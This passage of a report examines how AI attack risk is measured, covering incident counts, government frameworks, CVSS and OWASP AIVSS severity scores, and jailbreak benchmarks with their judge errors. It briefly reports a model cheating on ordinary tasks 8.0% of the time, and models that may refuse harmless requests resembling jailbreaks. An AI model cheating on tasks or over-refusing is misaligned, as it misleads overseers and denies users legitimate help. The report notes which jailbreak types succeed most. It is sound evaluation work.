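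The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Even in a random sample, 5 out of 139 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The survey also counts people who have noticed an attack, not attacks per system per year, so someone who saw one attack in a decade counts the same as someone who sees one every day.

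Many victims may never notice an attack. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice one, on a scale of 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested guesswork, and the team could not use them. Detection is also technically difficult. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting altered inputs is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, so a system that attackers can fool is also likely to undercount attacks.

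Incident databases avoid the problem of small samples but depend on incidents becoming public. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combined earlier reports with new ones and counted only 32 AI security incidents. Key facts about the company and the application were often missing. Many of the incidents resulted from neglecting standard security practices, which a robustness test would not cover.

The much larger AI Incident Database relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 of its incidents to 47 AI suppliers. The database also covers discrimination and misinformation, so most entries may not involve an attacker. Press coverage probably favours famous companies and dramatic failures, so a case in which a resident tricked a small town's chatbot would be unlikely to appear.

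The newest figures have the same limits. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of serious cases. The counts also cover every kind of harm from AI and aren't adjusted for the growing number of systems in use, so they can't show whether a typical system became more likely to be attacked. The paper also cites an 89% annual increase in attacks, reported by the security company CrowdStrike, but that figure covers attacks by criminals who use AI, whatever their target.

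Expert opinion can fill some of the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected 272 experts' judgements on AI risks, including attacks on AI systems. One expert expected "frequent substantial incidents", with catastrophe unlikely but plausible. Experts can draw on cases that never became public, but their judgements are forecasts, and experts who read the same news may make the same errors.

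An organisation can learn more about its own system by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend. A successful attack on a classifier produces a wrong answer, so the error rate sets an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks, and the checker does not need to work out which errors were caused by attacks. If 300 random decisions contain no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that successful attacks make up less than about 1% of decisions. That could still mean about 1,000 successful attacks in 100,000 decisions, and the limit applies only to the period the sample came from.

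A governance board may not need an exact success rate to make a decision. Suppose that Supplier A's assistant would save the city $100,000 a year and that, as before, each altered record costs $5,000. The expected harm would cancel the savings at 59 campaigns a year if 34% of them succeed, and at 500 if 4% do. Below 59 campaigns, the assistant is worth having at any success rate between 4% and 34%, and above 500 it is not. The board can therefore start with a rough estimate of the number of campaigns, and it needs a better test of the success rate only if that estimate falls between 59 and 500. It should consider the worst case separately, because a hundred small losses and one ruinous loss can produce the same average.

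### Three government frameworks

Governments offer boards several standard ways to make these judgements, each with a different starting point. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues starts from attacks. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), published by the French national cybersecurity authority ANSSI and co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries, starts from the whole system. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which Manchester Metropolitan University and the accountants Grant Thornton prepared, starts from individual weaknesses.

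| | Vassilev and colleagues | ANSSI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Type of attack | Whole system, with its suppliers and connections | Single vulnerability, by phase of the system's life |
| Inputs | Research literature, talks with experts, own research | Agencies' assessment, building on joint guidelines from 2023 | Two literature reviews, interviews with two experts and five client organisations |
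| Output | Classified attacks, with defences and their limits | Five risk scenarios, self-assessment questions and a checklist | Unranked tables of vulnerabilities and 23 case studies |
| Left to the owner | How much risk to accept | The risk analysis itself, and how much the AI may do unsupervised | Which vulnerabilities matter most |

The choice of unit affects what an owner notices. An attacker might hide instructions in a document so that Supplier A's assistant changes a resident's records. The NIST taxonomy classifies this as indirect prompt injection, one attack type among many. ANSSI places it in a scenario about attackers moving between connected systems, which draws attention to the link between the assistant and the records. In the British tables, the same attack involves at least two entries, poor checking of inputs and weak access controls. The British researchers evaluated each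 vulnerability independently and deliberately left out relationships between them. The combination is the main danger for the city, so ANSSI's approach fits this case best.

The frameworks also differ on whether to set priorities. The British researchers refused to rank vulnerabilities because a ranking would be subjective and they found no literature to base one on. ANSSI gives no probabilities either, but it makes some comparative judgements. It calls an attack on the computers that host an AI system "plausible and critical", and says that poisoning takes significant effort because developers are getting better at resisting it. Vassilev and colleagues, however, warn that free tools for corrupting images have increased the risk of large-scale attacks on training data, and that often no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. Both may be right, since poisoning one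 company's private data is harder than poisoning pictures on the open web. An owner would have to know where the supplier's data came from to decide which assessment applies.

None of the three produces a number, unlike severity scores such as CVSS for ordinary software and AIVSS for AI, which rate individual vulnerabilities. ANSSI comes closest to a decision rule, advising owners to consider first how sensitive the intended use is, to limit the automation of critical actions and to add human approval where necessary. A city that followed this advice would probably decide to have a clerk approve changes to records without waiting for an attack success rate.

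All three leave the final judgement to the system's owner, who may not know enough to make it. The British researchers interviewed five organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some were unaware that they used AI or of the risks it brought, while others knew of the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. Five organisations are too few to generalise from, but a larger survey suggests that the problem is common. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum finding that only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

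## Severity scores for AI vulnerabilities

Security staff usually score the severity of flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers multiple-choice questions about the flaw, eight of them in version 3.1, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Four questions cover how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what access it needs, and whether another person has to act, such as by opening a file. One, called Scope, covers whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The other three cover the harm to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data and services. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

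A CVSS score measures *severity*, which is only part of attack risk. Its designers intend the basic score to be the same for everyone who uses the software, so it leaves out how many people will attack a particular organisation and how much damage an attack would do there. If one city used Supplier A's assistant to change benefit records and another used it to book tennis courts, the same flaw would get the same basic score in both. Optional extra scores can adjust for local conditions.

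FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns against using it to measure risk. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS and found that 56% still used it in risk assessments. Only 55% used the optional scores.

### Disagreement between CVSS assessors

Even as a measure of severity, a CVSS score depends on who assigns it. Wunder and colleagues gave each participant short descriptions of four flaws and focused on three CVSS questions that experts had called difficult. For every flaw examined, about 60% of participants chose one answer to the Scope question and 40% chose the other. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope produces "10 coin tosses". Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether a malicious PDF that exploits Adobe Acrobat is a local or a network attack.

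One such disagreement can change the score by a full point. The official answers for the Acrobat flaw and a similar one in Google Chrome are the same except that the Acrobat flaw is classed as local and the Chrome flaw as network, and the scores are 7.8 and 8.8. An assessor who also decided that the damage from the Chrome flaw could spread would raise its score to 9.6 and its rating from High to Critical.

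Individual participants were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of the ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it.

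Assessors may disagree less in practice, because the researchers chose difficult questions, and real assessors usually know more about a flaw than a short description tells them and often check each other's scores. But the flaws weren't obscure, and they included the top three types on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. CVSS version 4.0 has since replaced Scope with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to other systems. That may help, but the study was done too early to test it.

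### CVSS and attacks on language models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests whether CVSS and three other scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, such as prompt injection and poisoning. Three language models rated each attack, and the researchers corrected misunderstandings and averaged the ratings to get the final one.

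The answers to most questions barely varied. For example, 55 of the 56 attacks got the same answer about where the attacker has to be, because people usually reach these models over a network. The researchers concluded that existing systems are inadequate for such attacks.

Their results support the narrower conclusion that many CVSS questions give an assessor little information about these attacks. The total scores still differ. For example, the eight poisoning attacks range from 5.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). Low variation doesn't prove the scores wrong either, since similar attacks may deserve similar scores. To find out whether the scores were right, the researchers would have had to compare them with evidence of actual harm.

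The ratings were also inconsistent. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings under one of the systems, the researchers asked it for distinct ones, and it changed several. Two jailbreaks have the same answers to all eight CVSS questions but scores of 7.5 and 7.1, even though the formula gives identical answers the same score. To check the models, the researchers had them rate nine known software flaws. The CVSS answers exactly matched the published ones for seven, but the models may have seen those answers in training.

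CVSS also does not include an attack's success rate. Its complexity metric has only two possible values, so a jailbreak that works on 2% of attempts can get the same score as one that works on 90%. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest including success rates in future systems. Severity scores would then be affected by all the problems of measuring those rates, such as unequal numbers of attempts and unreliable judges.

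### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has designed a severity score for AI agents called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 and describes it as a joint publication with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The score starts from CVSS version 4.0 and adds to it, on the theory that a flaw does more damage in an agent that can act alone, use powerful tools and remember what it has read. Assessors rate ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

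| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts directly drive actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Bases decisions on broad data about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards |
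| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

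The part added to CVSS closes some of the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated or described a working attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. With the default values of 0.97 and 1:

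- CVSS 5.0, factor sum 9: 5 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 9.4 (Critical)
- CVSS 8.0, factor sum 3: 8 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 8.6 (High)

The agent with more power gets the higher score, even though its flaw is technically less severe. This is reasonable in principle, as the city's two enquiry assistants show, but the method may count the same power twice. OWASP tells assessors to include everything the agent can reach through its tools when they calculate the CVSS score, and the tools factor then raises the score again.

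AIVSS adds the most to the CVSS scores of minor flaws, so the result can depend more on the agent than on the flaw. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low under CVSS alone. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High, so the new score separates them less well.

The largest increase, from 2.1 to 7.1, is for an assistant that an attacker gradually steers into giving inaccurate answers. In such cases OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or adding human oversight, and warns that patching the flaw alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". But a patch may reduce the danger much more than the score. If a patch made this flaw harmless and cut its CVSS score to zero, the formula would still give 6.3, a Medium rating.

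The mitigation factor creates the opposite problem. When the assessor rates a system's defences as strong, the factor is 0.67, so no flaw can score above 6.7, which is Medium. A board that stopped any system with a High or Critical flaw would therefore never stop such a system, and even its worst possible flaw would rank below the assistant that gives inaccurate answers. OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus to reflect its view that no defence removes all the risk. It calls the value provisional until organisations report how well their defences work.

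Assessors also have to decide where in the score to count a defence. Suppose a flaw in Supplier A's assistant has a CVSS score of 5.0 and a factor sum of 6, which gives an overall score of 7.9. The city then has a clerk approve every change to a record. If the assessor accounts for the clerk by lowering autonomy from 1 to 0, the score falls to 7.4, which is still High. If the assessor treats the clerk as a strong mitigation instead, the score falls to 5.3, and doing both gives 5.0, both of which are Medium. A clerk who catches 95% of fraudulent changes cuts expected harm by 95%, but none of these scores reflects that reduction.

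### Adding ordinal ratings

An *ordinal* scale ranks items but doesn't show how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by a minute. An *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has equal steps, so differences and averages are meaningful.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, and users must not average the scores of different flaws. A board therefore gets a separate score for each flaw and no approved way to combine them into one score for a product. The number of flaws listed also depends on how thoroughly someone searched for them.

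The warning also applies to how AIVSS calculates each score. "Absent", "partial" and "full" are ordinal ratings, yet the method adds ten of them and multiplies the total. This assumes that "partial" is exactly halfway to "full" and that every factor matters equally. Long-term memory, for example, counts as much as unsupervised control of a critical system.

These assumptions can decide which flaw ranks first. For example, two flaws might both have a CVSS score of 5.0, the first in an agent with all ten factors partly present and the second in an agent with four fully present and six absent. Their factor sums are 5 and 4, so they score 7.4 (High) and 6.9 (Medium). If "partial" counted as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first flaw would score 6.5 and rank below the second, even though the assessors' judgements had not changed. A value of 0.3 would preserve the order of the ratings just as well as 0.5.

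OWASP tells users to rely on severity bands and ignore small differences within them, so 9.4 and 9.7 count as equal. This removes some false precision, but the bands depend on the same arithmetic. In the example, changing "partial" to 0.3 moved the first flaw from High to Medium. Bands also exaggerate small differences at their edges. One of OWASP's worked examples, about an insider who corrupts an agent's memory, scores 8.9. Raising its rating for tools from partial to full would increase the score to 9.1 and move the flaw from High to Critical.

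The other part of the defence is to use decision trees alongside the score. OWASP is adapting one such method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), for AI agents. An SSVC assessor answers questions such as whether a working attack exists and whether it could endanger the public. Each combination of answers leads to a decision about how urgently to act, from "defer" to "immediate", so nobody has to add ordinal ratings. This is closer than a score to what a governance body needs, because the output is an action.

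A decision tree still depends on the assessor's judgement, and it may not separate AI attacks well. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested several scoring systems, including the decision tree SSVC, 13 of the 16 poisoning attacks and jailbreaks that use knowledge of the model's inner workings were rated "immediate" under SSVC, so a system owner facing those 13 would still have to decide which to address first.

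### Tests of agreement and prediction

A trust score that relied on AIVSS would need evidence that different assessors reach similar results and that flaws with higher scores do more harm. The scoring guide for version 0.8 reports no test of either.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that raters using the earlier version 0.5 tend to agree. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond the Mandate* to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments for users. They then asked eight raters to score threats independently. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the researchers' band.

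That is much better than the CVSS results, but it is easy to agree on bands when most threats belong in the same band. Only 8 of the 48 threats reached High in any of the set-ups the researchers considered. If five-sixths of the threats were in one band and the rest in another, two people assigning bands at random in those proportions would agree 72% of the time.

The result is also weak evidence about version 0.8, which uses a different formula. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. Aviv and colleagues describe a threat in which an attacker reuses a payment authorisation, with a CVSS score of 8.9 (High) and a factor sum of 4. Version 0.5 gives it 6.3 (Medium), and version 0.8 would give it 9.3 (Critical) if the factor sum stayed the same. The sum might change a little because version 0.8 also replaced one of the ten factors. A procurer comparing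 two suppliers' AIVSS scores would have to check that both used the same version.

Assessors may agree less on single ratings than on bands. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) tested a different set of AI security ratings by having two assessors score the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. They disagreed most when a control was documented but nothing proved that it was in force.

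Small disagreements like these would matter in AIVSS if they all went the same way. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, a one-step difference on one factor changes the result by about a quarter of a point, so four such differences in the same direction would change it by about one point.

OWASP's own examples suggest assessors might interpret the factors differently. In one, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive, and several ratings describe the criminal's deepfake agent instead of the system under attack. In another, an agent at a water treatment plant gets the full multi-agent rating for working with physical equipment, although the definition refers to other agents or services.

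The evidence that severity scores predict attacks is even weaker. For ordinary software, a separate score, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. AIVSS only records whether an attack already exists, and its threat multiplier gives a demonstrated attack almost the same weight as one in active use. OWASP argues that this is realistic because attackers can reuse prompt injections without writing code, and AI can quickly turn a published description into a working attack. This is plausible, but many demonstrated attacks may never be used, and a multiplier of 0.97 does not distinguish them from those that will be.

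The closest thing to a validation of AIVSS is a December 2025 survey in which contributors to the project ranked the ten types of risk behind the worked examples. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents helped to build the system. Their ranking also differs from the scores. They placed manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most serious risks, but its example has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, yet that example scores 9.4. The comparison is rough because each example describes only one scenario. A better test would score many flaws in deployed agents, then check which ones attackers used and how much damage those attacks did.

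## Grades and composite scores

A trust score for a whole product has to combine its measures, unlike OWASP's severity scores, which users must not average across flaws. The fourth premise is that the combined score keeps the information the decision needs. Whether it does depends largely on the rule for combining the measures.

### Averages, worst cases and relative grades

Suppose testers have measured the success rates s₁ to sₙ of n kinds of attack on one system. They could combine the rates in three ways:

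- *Weighted average:* w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights w add up to 1.
- *Worst case:* the highest of the n rates.
- *Relative grade:* the system's overall failure rate divided by that of a chosen reference system, with a grade for each range of results.

An average can favour a system with one severe weakness, as these two invented chatbots show:

| Attack success rate | Role-play | Coded text | Translation | Prompt injection | Average | Worst case |
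|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chatbot | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Uneven chatbot | 1% | 1% | 1% | 25% | 7% | 25% |

The uneven chatbot has the better average because it resists three of the attacks almost perfectly. But attackers choose their attacks, so anyone who discovers that prompt injection works can use it every time and succeed on 25% of attempts. No attack succeeds against the even chatbot more than 10% of the time.

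The ranking also depends on the weights. The table weights all four attacks equally. If prompt injection had more than 37.5% of the weight and the other three shared the rest, the even chatbot would have the better average.

Scoring a system by its worst result makes sense if the attacker knows the best method, but it ignores all the other results. A chatbot with one weakness gets the same score as a chatbot with four equally bad ones. It also penalises thorough testing. If 20 kinds of attack all had a true success rate of 10% and testers tried each on 100 requests, chance alone would typically push the highest measured rate to about 16%. A system with the same true rates would tend to look better if it were tested on only two kinds of attack.

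The makers of a relative grade don't have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, only which systems are better or worse than the reference. As a result, the grade doesn't show the absolute failure rate. The best-documented example for jailbreaks comes from AILuminate, a family of benchmarks that the non-profit association MLCommons publishes partly to inform purchasers.

### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

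*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, a draft released in October 2025. The main test starts with 1,200 prompts from a public set, which cover twelve hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Testers send each prompt to the system unchanged to get a baseline. Software then applies each of a range of known jailbreak tactics to every prompt, such as wrapping it in a role-play or translating it, and testers send those versions too. A language model labels each response as violating or non-violating.

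The *Resilience Gap* is the difference between the two results:

Resilience Gap = % acceptable responses to ordinary prompts − % acceptable responses under attack

Across 39 text systems, the share of acceptable responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. The gap measures how much attacks worsen a system's responses, not how safe the system is, so a system that gave a harmful answer to every prompt, attacked or not, would have a gap of zero.

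MLCommons therefore also grades each system twice, once on ordinary prompts and once under attack. Four of the five grades are multiples of the reference system's failure rate, meaning its share of violating responses. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the page that presents the results, lists the cut-offs, and they imply a reference that failed about 15.4% of the time. The last column shows what the cut-offs would be with a weaker reference:

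| Grade | Failure rate compared with the reference | Failure rate in version 0.5 | If the reference failed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Not compared | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half | Up to 7.7% | Up to 10% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% | 10% to 30% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% | 30% to 60% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 46.3% or more | 60% or more |

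If the reference fails 20% of the time, a system that fails 29% of the time has a ratio of 1.45 and is graded "Good". If the reference failed only 5% of the time, the same system would be graded "Poor". If the reference failed 67% of the time, even a system that failed on every prompt would be graded "Good", since 100/67 is just under 1.5. Goel and colleagues write that "Good" or better reflects a "competitive level of safety" for a general chatbot at the present state of the art. That helps a procurer choose between chatbots, but a governance board could easily take "Good" to mean that a system is safe enough.

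No system was graded Excellent on either test. Three were graded Very Good on ordinary prompts, and none did better than Good under attack. Thirty-five of the 39 got a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. MLCommons used the same cut-offs for both tests, so a lower grade under attack means a higher measured failure rate. If it had graded attacked systems against a reference that was also under attack, much of the drop would have disappeared.

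The failure rate behind each grade is an average that weights every tactic equally. Goel and colleagues found that the two strongest tactics had a large effect and the weakest almost none, and they acknowledge that including weak tactics dampens the effect of strong ones. For example, if one of 19 tactics defeated a system every time and the other 18 defeated it 2% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 7.2%. The system would be graded "Very Good" by the cut-offs of version 0.5, even though an attacker who knew the strongest tactic would always succeed.

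Goel and colleagues say that the grades are not "an assessment of risk". They point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so one could argue that any failure rate above zero represents nearly the same risk. They intend the benchmark to show the gap between ordinary and attacked behaviour and to encourage developers to close it. Equal weights and a relative scale are reasonable choices for that purpose.

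### Judge errors in the grades

The judge had the best balance of errors among five candidates the team tested on 921 items with known answers. It wrongly passed 17.1% of violating responses (the *false non-violating rate*) and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones (the *false violating rate*). The team preferred false alarms to missed failures and rejected a candidate that flagged only 1.3% of acceptable responses but missed 84.8% of violating ones.

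Goel and colleagues concede that this accuracy would not be acceptable in a finished benchmark. They argue, however, that the judge gives a stable signal and that the "noise-compensating structure" of the grades allows meaningful estimates of each system's performance. In its FAQ, MLCommons lists error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" among the benchmark's limitations.

The reply is partly right. Wide grades absorb small random errors, and if the judge makes the same mistakes on every system, the systems stay in the right order. But shared errors do not cancel when one failure rate is divided by another. As an illustration, apply the formula for judge errors with the measured rates, so that the judge detects 82.9% of real failures and flags 29.7% of acceptable responses:

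reported failure rate = 0.829 × true rate + 0.297 × (1 − true rate)

A reference system that truly failed 5% of the time would have a reported failure rate of 32%, and a system that truly failed 30% of the time would have a reported rate of 46%. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, so the second system would be graded "Good" despite failing six times as often. False alarms make the reported rates of all systems more similar, which pulls grades towards the middle of the scale.

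The same formula can also run backwards, from the reported rate to the true one. This is again only an illustration, because it assumes that the judge's error rates were the same for every response:

- Under attack: (0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 19%
- Ordinary prompts: (0.201 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ −18%

On this assumption, the true failure rate under attack was about half the reported 39.9%. The same assumption gives a negative failure rate for ordinary prompts, which is impossible, so the judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on those prompts than on the 921 items.

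The difference arises because the team had rewritten those items with the jailbreak tactics, and attacks often produce stories, code or half-translated text that is hard to judge. An ordinary forbidden request more often gets a plain refusal, which almost any judge can recognise. Error rates measured on attacked prompts are therefore a poor guide to error rates on ordinary ones.

A judge that makes more false alarms under attack can create a Resilience Gap by itself. For example, suppose a system truly fails 10% of the time in both tests. If the judge detected 82.9% of failures in both but wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable responses to ordinary prompts and 29.7% of those to attacks, the reported failure rates would be 12.8% and 35.0%. That gap of 22 points would be larger than the 19.8-point average that MLCommons found, even though the attacks had no effect on the system. The 5% is hypothetical,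 and other tests leave no doubt that jailbreaks work. But without the judge's error rates for both kinds of prompt, nobody can tell how much of the 19.8 points is a real increase in failures.

The judge's error rate probably also differed between systems. Of the three systems graded Very Good on ordinary prompts, one dropped to Fair under attack. The other two must have dropped to Good, which required a reported failure rate below 23.1%. In its own test, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. At that rate, these two systems would have earned only a Fair even if all their responses had been acceptable, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of their responses. A relative grade cannot compensate for errors that affect one system more than another.

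### The 2026 releases

MLCommons has since published two further versions. Version 0.7, from February 2026, is a method for choosing attacks rather than a set of results. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that well-publicised jailbreaks dominate most test sets, so a system can look robust because it resists familiar attacks. They place each attack in exactly one category, based on how it works, so that an auditor can check which kinds a benchmark covers. In its announcement, MLCommons (2026) also warned that a judge's overall accuracy can mask "systematic blind spots", and recommended measuring accuracy separately for each family of attacks.

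Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report the first full results with named systems, in October 2026. The panel consists of eight open-weight models, of which three have up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and five are larger. The main changes are:

| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
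| Text systems | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Starting prompts | 1,200 in 12 hazard categories | 264 in 11 hazard categories |
| Failure rate, ordinary prompts | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Failure rate under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| False non-violating rate | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| False violating rate | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the two gaps that AI systems became much harder to jailbreak within a year, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. The average across all eight models was 7.6, so the five larger ones averaged roughly zero.

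Three of the large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, even failed less often under attack than on ordinary prompts. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, they may not have understood the disguised requests, or the judge may not have understood their answers. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and only the first would be a reason to trust the model more. A model that refuses anything resembling a known jailbreak might also refuse harmless requests with the same form.

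The pooled figures combine hazards and attack types with very different failure rates. On violent crime, the systems failed 1.6% of the time on ordinary prompts and 16.7% under attack. On sexual content, the failure rate fell slightly under attack, from 20.3% to 17.7%. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, while several other types, including coded text, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. An attacker who knew this would start with role-play, so the overall rate of 18.7% understates how often even a modestly informed attacker could succeed.

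The new judge follows a more detailed procedure, scoring each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and, separately, on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. The separate scores make disagreements easier to trace, but the false violating rate rose from 29.7% to 37.9%.

The judge's 37.9% false alarm rate cannot apply to the responses behind the published results, even those under attack. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses, the reported failure rate would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.7%. The judge's false alarm rate on these responses must therefore have been at most about half the rate in its own test. The most likely reason is that the test responses were unrepresentative. They came from only 15 starting prompts, and human labels varied more with the system that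 wrote the response than with the person who labelled it. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the failure rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

The reference system also adds uncertainty. In version 1.0, it is the second-best on ordinary prompts among only three smaller models in the panel. If it failed on 11% of its 264 ordinary prompts, sampling error alone would leave its true failure rate anywhere between about 8% and 15%. The upper limit for "Good" would then be between about 12% and 23%, so the grade of a system with an 18% failure rate could depend on chance in the reference system's test.

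Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of human-labelled responses, a new judge and more kinds of attack for version 1.1. The current version covers only single text messages, not longer conversations or systems that use tools, so a city could not use it to assess the power of Supplier A's assistant to change residents' records.

### Weighted composites and profiles

Other scores combine measures of different things. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index to help "users and decision-makers" choose between AI models. The index draws on five evaluations and combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would rank highest. The index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests because it covers only harms that almost everyone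 condemns.

How much more heavily can decide the ranking. Take two invented models and a simple weighted average:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score if refusals count for 70% | Score if refusals count for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 99% | 70% | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| Helpful model | 90% | 95% | 91.5 | 91.0 |

The helpful model scores higher with the first set of weights, and the cautious one scores higher with the second. Neither set is wrong. A city that runs a public enquiry line may prefer the helpful model, since most residents ask harmless questions and a refusal sends them back to the telephone queue. A school might prefer the cautious one. With either set of weights, the scores differ by about two points at most, so a reader can't tell from them that the helpful model answers ten times as many harmful requests.

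The conditions of the test affect such scores too. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services, but ran open-weight models on its own computers without separate safety filters. This fairly simulates what a determined attacker could do, because anyone can run an open-weight model without filters. It is less fair to a supplier whose product puts good filters around an open-weight model. The index also leaves for later versions privacy and malicious use of tools, the two things the city most needs to know about.

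Some composites with "trust" in their names do not measure resistance to attacks. NetTrustScore, proposed in 2020 for neural networks, rewards a classifier for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. In its simplest form, an answer given with confidence c scores c if correct and 1 − c if not, and the overall score is an average. A classifier that sorted ordinary photographs correctly and confidently would score close to 1, even if slight tampering with the photographs always made it give wrong answers. The score may help detect overconfidence, but a buyer who knew only its name would expect it to measure much more than that.

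The alternative to a composite is a *profile*, a set of separate results. The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, published in 2025, gives a system a level on each of five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A reader would notice a low level for security beside a high one for usability. *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML* instead proposed a single score, in which a high mark in one category could make up for a low one in another.

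Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also reports its results separately. It covers 17 benchmarks and has a report for each of 78 model releases. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and an 8.0% rate of cheating on ordinary tasks. The average of the three, 6.6%, is not the probability of any event, because it mixes what attackers can extract from the model with what the model does unprompted. A buyer would respond to these problems differently.

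Buyers can sometimes rank two products from their profiles without using weights. If the tests were comparable and one product does at least as well on every measure and better on one, it is the better choice whatever the buyer's priorities. If each product is better on some measures, the buyer has to choose weights, and may know the intended use well but understand the measurements poorly.

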